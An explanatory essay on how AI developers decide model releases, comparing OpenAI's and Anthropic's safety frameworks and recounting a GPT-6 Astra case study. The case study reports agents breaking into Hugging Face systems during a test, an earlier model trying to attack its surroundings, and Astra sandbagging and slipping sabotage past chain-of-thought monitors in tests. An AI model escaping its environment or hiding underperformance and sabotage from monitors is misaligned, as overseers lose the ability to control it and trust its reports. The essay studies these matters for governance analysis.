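# How AI developers use checklists, scope limits and referral to settle contested release decisions

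## What is being decided, and what does it mean to leave it to procedure?

A release decision is a developer's choice about whether to make an AI model available and, if so, when, to whom and with what safeguards. It covers internal use as well as sale to the public. The decision is hard partly because nobody fully knows what a new model can do, and partly because the people it affects want different things. Security researchers want strong tools, hospitals and shopkeepers want those tools kept from criminals, and the company wants revenue and a good reputation.

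Developers rarely argue each release decision from scratch. Instead, they check the model against a written list, treat some questions as outside the review, or refer a question to someone else. A company can follow these procedures faithfully without anyone answering the question outsiders care about most, but the procedures can also be a good way to answer it.

### One model and four ways to release it

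Suppose a company has trained a model that finds flaws in software. Given a program's code, it lists the weak points, often with a working method of exploiting them. A bank's security team would use the list to repair the program, and a criminal would use it to break in. This example is invented, but it is close to what existing systems can do. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 competition in which one AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software, along with some that nobody had planted.

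The company has roughly four options. The last involves the model's weights, which are the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the company.

| Option | Who gains | Who loses or carries the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the model | Owners of unrepaired software, until someone else builds a similar model | Defenders who could have found their own flaws first; the company, which earns nothing from it |
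| Give it to vetted partners | The partners and the users of their software | Organisations outside the group, which may have the same flaws |
| Offer it to everyone, with blocks on harmful requests | Most users, including small security teams | Victims of attackers who get past the blocks; defenders whose honest requests the blocks refuse |
| Publish the weights | Researchers, poorer organisations, anyone who must keep code private | Victims of attackers who remove the safeguards |

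Withholding a model may be the cautious choice for a while, but the flaws stay in the software whether or not anybody looks for them, and the company's own staff still have the model. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes the general tension between openness, which shares power, and closedness, which limits harm.

Some developers already restrict certain cybersecurity products to vetted organisations, as Bengio and colleagues report, but a developer cannot fully monitor whether approved users share passwords or screens. Weights can also leak. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only as a service hosted on its own servers, but Solaiman notes that the weights leaked 12 days later.

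The difficulty with blocks is deciding how strict to make them. A filter that refuses most requests about hacking also refuses many of the people trying to fix security flaws, while a determined attacker can rephrase a request or split it into harmless-looking steps. So an engineer who adjusts the filter is shifting a burden from one group to another, possibly without thinking of it that way.

Publishing the weights differs from the other release options because the company cannot reverse it. Hosting sites can take a model down, but copies remain, and nobody can force the people who hold them to install a fix. But publishing would also let a hospital run the model on its own machines without sending its code to an outside party, and let researchers with little money study and adapt it.

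Real developers have more than four options. Solaiman distinguishes six levels of access, and *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) rejects the choice between open and closed as a false dichotomy. *Beyond Release* (2025) adds that people's access to a model depends on resources and ease of use as well as on its release. For example, a clinic gains little from released weights if it lacks computers powerful enough to run them. An easy-to-use chat window may help a criminal with few computer skills even if the model behind it is closed.

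### Questions of fact and questions of value

Some of the company's questions are factual. It needs to know how good the model is at finding flaws compared with the tools attackers already have, what share of harmful requests the blocks stop, how quickly the owners of vulnerable software repair it once they learn of a flaw, and how soon a competitor will sell something similar.

Tests give only rough answers to these questions. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 one AI system placed in the top 3% of a high-school hacking contest but solved nothing in a professional one. A developer that had looked only at the high-school result would have overestimated the system's hacking ability. Still, better evidence should bring people closer to agreement on these questions.

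Now suppose the company knows for certain that offering the model to everyone, with blocks, would prevent 200 break-ins over the next year, mostly at large firms that repair flaws within days. It would also cause 40, mostly at small clinics running old software that nobody maintains. (These numbers are invented too.) One person concludes that the company should release the model because there would be 160 fewer break-ins overall. Another objects that the clinics never agreed to the risk, and that a company may not protect its customers by exposing strangers to harm. A third would accept the release if the company paid for the clinics' repairs. All three agree on the numbers, so more testing would not change their minds.

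A contested value tradeoff is a choice like this one, between goods or harms that informed people weigh differently, so more facts alone would not settle it. In the example, people may disagree about how much benefit justifies a given risk to third parties, and also about who has the right to impose that risk. Someone who finds 200 against 40 a fair exchange can still doubt that the company collecting the revenue should be the one to make it.

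Writers on release acknowledge both problems. Solaiman observes that personal values about openness weigh heavily in these decisions, and reports that only about half of natural language processing researchers think professionals should be responsible for later misuse of a system they release. Bengio and colleagues ask what level of risk is acceptable, and find no established mechanism for checking a developer's own answer before release. That answer is an act of risk acceptance, the judgement that the risk remaining after safeguards may be taken.

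Questions of fact and value partly overlap. Whether to test the blocks for another month is a question about evidence, but anyone deciding it has to consider how bad a mistake would be, and for whom. The distinction is still worth keeping, because people can mistake a test result, which bears only on the factual part, for an answer to the whole question.

### Deciding on the merits

A person decides on the merits when she answers the value question itself, with reasons, for the particular model. The best-known early example is OpenAI's decision about GPT-2, a text generator it announced in February 2019. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it was withholding the full model because people might use it to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. It released a much smaller version and admitted that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today".

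In May OpenAI released the next size up and listed what it had considered. The list included how easily different users could produce coherent text, how soon others would publish a comparable model, what uses and misuses had come to light, the demand for beneficial uses, and what stakeholders and outside experts thought. People at the company weighed these factors by judgement rather than by a formula, and took the experts' opinions as advice.

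By the last stage, nine months after the announcement, the timing of the release rested partly on weighing the merits and partly on following an existing plan. OpenAI still gave reasons on the merits for publishing the full model. Readers had rated its text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, barely above the 6.72 for the next smaller version, and the company had seen no strong evidence of misuse. But larger language models from other developers had been available since August, and OpenAI said it had kept to its original schedule to give the field a test case of a complete staged release.

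### Three procedures

*Checking against a list.* The developer fixes a set of tests, conditions or sign-offs in advance and releases the model once it has met them all. For the flaw-finding model, the list might require that the hacking tests are complete, outside specialists have attacked the blocks, the terms of use forbid break-ins, and monitoring is on. The developer can then release the model without anyone having to compare the clinics with the banks.

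Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023) includes a checklist for highly capable models under restricted access. The checklist runs from early research to the model's retirement and divides its items into baseline and recommended practices. One baseline item is to set up structures, such as a safety board or an ethics review, that define guidelines on release, "including when a model should not be released". A company satisfies this item by having a process for deciding when not to release a model, but the item doesn't specify what the process should conclude.

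A release team can set a question aside by declaring it out of scope. Suppose a volunteer who maintains a free program used by thousands of websites writes to an AI company about its new model. She says it will lead to more reports of flaws than she can handle, half of them mistaken, and that she has two evenings a week to read them. The release team replies that its review covers only severe harms. The reply may be accurate, but it doesn't settle whether the burden on her should count in the release decision.

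Scope limits of this sort go back to the first safety frameworks, the published policies in which developers state which severe risks they test for and what they do when a model reaches a stated level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) limited the company's commitments to catastrophic risks, such as "thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage" directly caused by a model and impossible without it. Forty break-ins at small clinics would almost certainly fall far below that scale, so a team could apply such a policy correctly without having to decide anything about them.

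A developer can refer the decision to another body. For example, if the company cannot agree whether foreign hospitals should be among its vetted partners, it can ask a government agency and commit to following its answer. The developer then does not weigh the question on its merits, though the agency may well do so.

Companies also refer questions for advice only, without handing over the decision. *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* (Samadi, 2026) describes such an arrangement at OpenAI, where an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risk that remains after safeguards and the company's leadership makes the final decision on whether to go ahead.

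The rough difference between advice and procedure is what happens when the person in charge thinks the answer is wrong. She can reject advice, and if she follows it the decision is still hers. Under a procedure, the answer stands unless she makes an exception. So release is allowed once the checklist is complete, the volunteer's question stays outside the review, and the agency's ruling is binding. In practice the difference is one of degree. Leaders who have never departed from an advisory group's view may have handed it the decision, even if their framework formally leaves the decision with them.

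### Open and silent deferral

A developer can defer to a procedure openly by adopting a rule such as "If the model scores below this level on the hacking tests, the product manager may release it without further review." If the company publishes the rule, outsiders can read it and object that the level is too high or that the tests don't account for the clinics.

Deferral can also happen silently, because nobody asks whether a risk is acceptable. Suppose testers measure what they were instructed to measure and report a pass. The product manager takes the pass to mean that somebody has weighed the risk to third parties, while the testers assume that weighing it is the product manager's job. Each has acted reasonably within their remit (the questions they have authority to consider). The developer releases the model, and there is no rule to criticise and no record of a choice.

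Even so, relying on procedure is not in itself evasive. People who write a rule in advance can decide on the merits with more time and without the pressure of a launch date, and the rule then applies their decision to the cases they expected. A referral may move the question to people with a better claim to answer it, which matters a good deal if the objection was that the company had no right to decide for the clinics. A framework can also leave room for discretion, the freedom to decide a case where no rule dictates the answer. In Samadi's account of OpenAI's arrangement, the leadership keeps that discretion.

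The suspicion of evasion is fair when nobody considered the value question at any stage, whether in writing the rule or in handling the referral, but the company presents the result as though someone had.

### What accountability means here

If an attacker uses the model to steal a clinic's patient records, somebody will ask who is accountable. The term is often used loosely, but the political scientist Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines it narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum to which the actor must explain and justify their conduct. The forum can be a superior, a journalist, a parliament or a court. It must be able to ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

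A ruined reputation counts as a consequence, as does a forum's power to block a decision, so fines are not required. Consequences must be possible, even if they never follow. Bovens argues that without that possibility, the actor is merely providing information. He also distinguishes accountability from transparency and consultation, which people often mistake for it. Transparency is not enough, because publishing a document does not put it before a particular forum that will examine it. Consultation comes before the decision, whereas accountability in his sense looks back on conduct.

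In a later paper, *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens distinguishes this mechanism from accountability as a virtue, the quality people praise when they call an official accountable. A developer might have the virtue without the mechanism. Its staff could be conscientious and publish a long system card (a report on a model's tests, safeguards and release decision), and the clinic might still have no one to question. Procedures can make this problem worse. The writer Dan Davies uses the term "accountability sink" for an arrangement in which people leave a decision to a procedure and nobody can be made to answer for it.

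### From GPT-2 to legislation

The GPT-2 release started a public argument about whether developers should withhold models at all. The online magazine The Gradient published essays on both sides. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the company, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to generate, and *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* asked it to release the model.

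Over the following years, developers moved from one-off judgements towards standing policies. Anthropic credits the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, with first suggesting "responsible scaling policies", and says it was the first major AI company to publish one, in September 2023. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. According to the UK government, the companies would state which risks they judged intolerable, take input on their thresholds from trusted actors, including home governments, and in the most extreme cases "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined by February 2025.

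Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or revised frameworks during 2025. Lawmakers had by then begun to turn parts of this voluntary practice into legal duties, notably in California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's AI Act with its Code of Practice. According to Samadi, OpenAI has since written a separate governance framework that relates its internal procedures to both.

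## How do company frameworks turn a release decision into steps?

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish the steps a new model goes through from testing to release. At each company, the framework names the dangers to test for, and staff report their findings to senior people, who decide on release. The companies differ on when reviews happen, what reviewers may consider and who has to agree. At both, a lot depends on phrases such as "sufficiently minimize", which someone has to interpret again for each model.

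### Choosing which dangers to track

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: cyberattack, help with biological and chemical weapons, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research.

A danger must meet five criteria to get onto this list. There must be a plausible route from an AI model to the harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the capability involved. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It must be "net new", meaning nobody could have caused it in the same way, at the same scale or cost, with the tools available in about 2021. Its effects must be immediate or impossible to remedy.

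Whether a danger meets OpenAI's criteria is largely a factual matter, but choosing the criteria required judgment. For instance, requiring that a danger be measurable excludes serious harms that nobody yet knows how to test for. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in the 2025 version of its framework because the risks did not fit the definition of severe harm. It now addresses political manipulation through its usage rules.

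OpenAI keeps a second list of dangers to study, including a model's ability to work alone for long periods and its tendency to hide its abilities during tests. These dangers can affect which safeguards OpenAI asks for, but it has not set High and Critical levels for them.

### Turning test results into a level

OpenAI tests every frontier model it plans to release, and also any agent that is a substantial advance, even if only OpenAI staff will use it. An agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself, for example by running programs. A big change to an existing model's availability, such as publishing its weights, can require a new review. In unclear cases the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, decides whether the framework applies. The group also approves the descriptions of how each kind of harm might happen.

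Testing begins with automated evaluations. For each one, OpenAI decides in advance what score would indicate that a model may have reached a threshold. It runs the tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses, because a determined attacker might get around the refusals. Even so, it treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

Staff collect the scores in a Capabilities Report, along with anything that affects how to read them. The Safety Advisory Group can then decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a "deep dive", which may involve outside experts or laboratory studies. The scores inform this decision, which OpenAI calls a "holistic judgment", but the group may discount a result if, for instance, the test was unsound.

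The framework has two levels, High for models that make an existing danger significantly worse and Critical for models that create a new kind of danger. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it can carry out a whole attack on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful flaws. It is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

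The flaw-finding model from the earlier example could be assigned to either level, depending on how people read "many" and "well-defended". A numerical threshold would leave less room for interpretation, but it would depend on its own assumptions.

OpenAI's framework requires safeguards on a model rated High before release. For a model rated Critical, it requires them during development as well, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. OpenAI must also halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would meet a Critical standard.

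### Deciding whether the safeguards are enough

Once a model has crossed a threshold, staff list the ways it could lead to severe harm, either through malicious users or by doing damage on its own. They choose safeguards against each of these, decide how to measure whether the safeguards work, and put the results in a Safeguards Report with an assessment of the remaining risk.

The Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones or narrower conditions of access.

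OpenAI lists what the group should consider when judging the remaining risk, but gives no figure for how small that risk must be. The list covers the model's capabilities, the ways they could cause harm, how well the safeguards work, and the risk that other developers' models already pose. It doesn't include the model's benefits. They probably affect the decision anyway, since OpenAI asks the group to keep its demands as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible", and disruption only matters if delay has a downside.

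OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, with oversight from the board's Safety and Security Committee. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's announcement of the framework's 2025 version, describes the question as whether a model is "safe enough to deploy". Answering it means deciding whether to accept the risk, and the people who decide also run the business.

As an exception, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without similar protection. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

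The reasoning behind this exception is that caution achieves less when an attacker can use a rival's model. That is a fair point about consequences, but it doesn't resolve the objection that the clinics never agreed to the risk, which remains true even if a second company also exposes them to it.

### How GPT-6 Astra went through the steps

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is the first model that OpenAI has placed at the Critical level. The company was already under pressure over security. In July, its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. Astra was not involved, but the incident affected how OpenAI handled Astra.

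| Date (2026) | What OpenAI decided | What people had to judge |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | It could not rule out that Astra was Critical | Whether a few days of early results justified acting before a firm finding |
| 7 August | To pause internal Astra work that lacked stricter security | Which work could safely continue |
| 28 August | To restart a large training run that it had held back | Whether the new security requirements were strict enough |
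| 1 September | Astra was Critical | Whether the attacks it had managed in tests met the definition |
| 1 September | The safeguards were sufficient for release | How much remaining risk to accept |
| 3 September | To begin with selected organisations, then paying users | Who should have access, and in what order |

The framework does not list "cannot rule out" among the findings the Safety Advisory Group can make. But OpenAI also asks staff to start work on safeguards when a model looks likely to cross a threshold, even without a formal finding, and its response to Astra was consistent with this. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced isolated test environments, tighter limits on Astra's access to networks and tools, and monitoring of every use of Astra as an agent.

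According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It is debatable whether this partial pause satisfied the framework's direction to halt development. OpenAI did not formally classify Astra as Critical until 1 September, and by then it could argue that it had specified the safeguards such a model needs.

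The evidence for the Critical finding came from automated tests and experts. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the test material might have leaked into Astra's training, so it built a new set from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on this set than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unreported flaws.

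Experts then tested Astra on a well-defended browser and operating system. It built an attack that escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer itself. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to get from an ordinary user's account to full control.

This is alarming, but the definition refers to "many" critical systems, and one browser and one operating system aren't obviously many. OpenAI may have had further results that it did not publish. Either way, people at the company decided that the evidence was enough. If they were wrong, they were too cautious, because a Critical finding brings stricter requirements.

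The other finding of 1 September, by contrast, allowed the release to go ahead. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of test requests meant to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation behind the Hugging Face incident, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned task. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs and Astra in none.

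These are large improvements, but no test result can show that they are enough. Astra failed to refuse about one request in twelve in the trickery test. OpenAI has other defences that may catch such requests, including automatic filters and closer monitoring of risky accounts. Someone still had to decide that the combination was good enough for a model that can break into well-defended systems.

Monitoring was an especially difficult part of that judgement. One of OpenAI's safeguards is to monitor the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, reported that Astra was harder to monitor in this way than Sol. When instructed to evade the monitors in testing, Astra could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it could sometimes get sabotage past the monitors.

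OpenAI responded that these results came mostly from artificial tests, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break security restrictions overall. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. The framework has no formula for working out whether a model that misbehaves less often but hides it better is safer or more dangerous than its predecessor.

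OpenAI dealt with some of the remaining risk by restricting access. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber functions. OpenAI planned to extend them later to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. The general release began on 3 September with a limited set of organisations. Paying ChatGPT users and outside developers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

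Everyone except the selected testers got a version of Astra with strict safeguards, which OpenAI warned would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security. It expected the safeguards to get in the way more at launch than it wanted in the long run. OpenAI accepted that a small security team might find Astra stopping halfway through a repair while a selected tester had no such trouble.

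OpenAI's posts of 7 August, 1 September and 3 September mostly use "we" and do not name the person or group that made the findings. They also do not report what the Safety Advisory Group recommended, whether the leadership agreed, or what the board's committee did. The framework gives all three bodies a role, and presumably each played it, but readers cannot tell from the posts who judged the remaining risk acceptable.

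### The promised rewrite and the new stage reviews

In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached the Critical level. It announced a rewrite on 18 August 2026. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported the company's view that the framework, most of which dated from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. Two weeks later OpenAI found that Astra met the 2025 version's definition of Critical.

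The new Preparedness Framework seems to have been slow to arrive. On 28 September, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was working on a framework for the safety documents it wanted before major training runs, which may or may not be the same framework. The posts dated 7 October to 9 November on OpenAI's *Safety* news page do not include a new Preparedness Framework.

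OpenAI has since changed its practice. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, divides a model's life into three stages. In the research stage, staff train and test the model inside sandboxes, closed environments that restrict what it can reach. In internal deployment, employees use it for practical work. In external deployment, people outside the company can use it. A model needs a safety review before each move to the next stage.

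At each stage, reviewers ask whether the combined protections are enough for what the model can do and what it can access. During training, when OpenAI is less sure how the model will behave, it relies more on sandboxes and monitoring, and it believes frontier training should have no live internet access. Later, it relies more on the model's good behaviour and on controls built into the product.

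The stage reviews treat the company's own use of a model as a separate decision, which makes sense after July, when the damage came from a test rather than a product. They also leave some uncertainty about who decides. OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's committee, which is looser than the 2025 framework's rule that all the group's recommendations go to the leadership.

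The Hugging Face incident also shows how a safeguard can fail because nobody applies it. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke out because, according to its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI has since made a new form of monitoring mandatory when it trains its most capable models with reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), which requires roughly 20% more computing. Under this rule, monitoring no longer depends on somebody guessing correctly that a particular model is dangerous.

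### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic reviews its models mainly on a schedule. Under version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all the company's models that are publicly available at the time, and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those in earlier reports.

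Anthropic can therefore release a new model without a new Risk Report. If the model is significantly more capable than every model whose main risks the company has already analysed in public, it must publish an analysis of the new one. If the model is only a little better, the existing report stands until the next one. Reviewing models together gives staff time to consider the risks as a whole, but it also means that many releases depend on a judgement that the new model is not very different from the last.

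The policy deals with catastrophic risks, by which Anthropic now means dangers such as threats to human existence or the breakdown of global systems. It sets four thresholds. Two concern help with chemical and biological weapons, one for known weapons and one for new kinds. Another concerns AI systems with enough access and independence to carry out sabotage with catastrophic consequences. The last concerns automating research in fields such as weapons development and AI itself.

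None of the four is about finding flaws in software, so the company in the earlier example would get a different first answer depending on whose framework it copied. The model might be High or Critical under OpenAI's framework, but hacking skill alone would not take it over a threshold under Anthropic's. Anthropic can still choose to assess other risks in its reports.

The decision itself goes through these steps:

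1. Anthropic's own specialists assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Other staff look for gaps and weak methods, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, approve the report. They also decide what it means for the company's plans to develop or release models.
4. They send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company.

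In the report, Anthropic must explain whether it believes the benefits justify the risks and, if so, why. This requirement is closer to deciding on the merits than anything in the list OpenAI gives its Safety Advisory Group. It puts the tradeoff in writing, so critics can challenge the reasoning. But Anthropic does not commit to any method of comparing benefits and risks, and the chief executive and the officer make the final judgment on a comparison that includes their own company's products.

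The two executives can accept a risk on their own if they think the benefits are large enough, and the board and the trust normally learn of the decision afterward. The board and the trust must approve the report only when "marginal risk" plays a major role in the argument for going ahead, meaning that Anthropic defends its models partly by pointing to the risk that other companies' models pose anyway. Requiring their approval is a sensible precaution, because any company in a race could make that argument. Someone must still decide whether the argument plays a major role, and the policy leaves questions of interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer.

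That officer has a lot of power, because the same person proposes changes to the policy, approves decisions under it and investigates reports that the company has broken it. Anthropic partly checks this power by letting staff complain to another executive, and a complaint about the officer must go to at least one board member.

Outside review is compulsory only in limited cases. Anthropic must arrange it when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out information that matters for judging the risk. The trust can also ask for a review. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish whatever they like, including criticism, except confidential details. Their comments may come too late to affect the decision, because Anthropic asks for them within 30 days of sending the report and doesn't require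 the executives to wait for them.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Risks with set thresholds | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, AI self-improvement | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, automated research |
| When a review happens | Before a covered model's release, and now between stages of development | Every three to six months, with extra analyses for much more capable models |
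| Who decides | Leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Who oversees | The board's Safety and Security Committee | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Are benefits weighed? | Not among the advisory group's listed considerations | Yes, and the report must give reasons |
| What if competitors are less careful? | OpenAI may lower its safeguards, on stated conditions | Anthropic may rely on this, but the board and trust must approve |

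The frameworks are similar partly because the companies read each other's work. OpenAI acknowledges that its paired reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel an earlier version of Anthropic's policy, and that Meta's framework helped shape OpenAI's five criteria.

### Which of Anthropic's steps are commitments

Anthropic's policy contains promises of different strengths that are easy to confuse. Much of the document is a table with one column for the company's own plans and another for what the whole industry should do.

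Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry are demanding. For models that could help design new biological weapons, for example, it recommends that a developer make a strong argument that the model will not make attackers significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, even if they steal it. But Anthropic states that it cannot commit to following these recommendations if other developers do not. It argues that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. Earlier versions of its framework, by contrast, tied the company's own progress to its safeguards regardless of what competitors did.

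Anthropic promises to keep its protections against known chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as they are now, including filters on dangerous requests and controls on who may bypass them. It also promises to publish its Risk Reports and follow its approval steps. It describes the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a separate list of planned improvements, as public targets and "not hard commitments".

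Some promises depend on what competitors do. If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level have good safety measures, it will delay until its own measures match theirs. The most likely case seems to be that several companies are at a similar level and some lack good safety measures. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider a pause.

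Even the firm commitments can involve a lot of judgement. Anthropic counts the research threshold as crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. The July 2026 revision added that the threshold stays uncrossed if overall progress is steady, even if it would have been far slower without AI tools. Anthropic admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

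Anthropic had run into a similar problem in February. An earlier version of the policy required extra work on a model that crossed a certain threshold for AI research. Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but added that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and took assessments "more subjective than we would like". The company still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, as it had promised to do for models of that strength, though the policy had not required it to make that promise. Doing the extra work anyway is reasonable when it is this hard to tell whether a model has crossed the threshold.

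Anthropic can also change the rules. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026 and revised it four more times by July. It publishes each new version by the day it takes effect and lists what has changed. Outsiders can follow the changes but can't vote on them.

Some of the changes followed the company's own lapses. In 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline in its policy. It said the delay had improved the tests, and the new version of the policy extended the interval to six months. The extension may well have been right, since rushed tests are of little use. Anthropic now also commissions an outside check, roughly once a year, on whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. The check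 is to "focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that the right people approved a Risk Report without judging whether they should have approved it.

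## Do thresholds remove value judgements or contain them?

Thresholds contain value judgements. Whoever sets one must decide how sure the company needs to be that a model is safe, and how much harm it is prepared to risk. Staff who then compare a test result with the threshold may have little left to decide, which is much of its appeal. But they are applying somebody's earlier judgement, which may have been poor or suited to a different model.

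### How much evidence is enough

Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim on incomplete evidence inductive risk. Richard Rudner gave the classic argument about it in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner observed that people would want much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Both claims are factual, but the standards differ because people care more about deaths than about defective buckles.

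A release team faces the same choice when it sets a pass mark. To show with 95% confidence that the blocks on the flaw-finding model fail less than 1% of the time, the team needs them to withstand about 300 independent attacks without a failure. Showing that they fail less than 0.1% of the time takes about 3,000 such attacks. The team can't derive the right standard from facts about the model. The 95% confidence level is also a convention, and someone more worried about the clinics could reasonably ask for 99%, which takes about 460 attacks for the 1% claim.

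A stricter standard makes a company less likely to release a dangerous model, but more likely to hold back a safe one that defenders could have used. OpenAI accepted more risk of holding back a safe model when it tightened security around Astra because it could not rule out that the model was Critical.

In 2024, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company stopped relying on tests specified in advance and began to require a positive case that a model was far enough below each threshold. The new standard seems stricter in one respect, since ambiguous results no longer count in the model's favour. But Anthropic also thought that fixed tests could be too conservative, and it dropped a numerical safety buffer because the science of testing could not support one. These changes gave staff more say over what counted as "far enough".

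### Leaving the decision to someone else

Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956). He argued that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable each one is and leave the decision to whoever has to act on it. One of his reasons was that people with different stakes may rely on the same claim. A doctor about to give a child polio vaccine needs to be surer that the batch contains no active virus than a vet about to give it to a monkey. A scientist who simply declares the batch safe cannot have used the right standard for both.

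At an AI company, testers following Jeffrey's approach might report a 0.5% chance that a model would lead to a serious attack within a year. Executives or a regulator would then decide whether that risk was acceptable.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the claim that this probability is correct, and that she needed enough evidence for that claim too. His argument is not quite complete, because Jeffrey can reply that she merely has a degree of belief and can report it without accepting anything further.

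Heather Douglas gave an answer that is harder to rebut. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), she pointed out that scientists make uncertain choices long before they reach a conclusion. Her main example was research on whether dioxins cause cancer. Pathologists disagreed about which of the same rat liver slides showed tumours. Someone had to classify the borderline slides before anyone could calculate a probability, and calling them all harmless would have made the chemical look safer.

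AI testers make similar choices. For Claude Mythos Preview, a model available only to selected partners, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives the highest score any version of the model reached on each automated biology test. Anthropic also compared the model's help with weapons to the help that tools available in 2023 could give. Both choices make danger easier to find. A team that averaged the scores and compared the model with other AI systems of 2026 would have reported a lower risk for the same model.

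Someone who agrees with Jeffrey can ask the testers to report these choices too, and the results under other assumptions. That would help, but the system card is already more than 240 pages long, and a busy executive will probably rely on the summary.

The summary doesn't contain the probabilities that Jeffrey's division of labour requires. Anthropic describes the catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". The phrase seems to combine an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is with a view of how much that likelihood matters. The company also acknowledges that its overall conclusion involves judgement calls. Mythos Preview scored near the maximum on many of the most objective tests, so staff relied more on noisy trends and colleagues' impressions of the model.

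Jeffrey's proposal is still a good aim, even if nobody can follow it fully. Executives can question a rough probability with stated assumptions more easily than the word "low".

Douglas also limits the role of values in *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009). She thinks they may properly affect how much evidence a scientist demands, but should not stand in for evidence. So the number of clinics at risk is a good reason to test the blocks for longer. An approaching launch date may be a reason to hurry, but it is not evidence that the blocks work.

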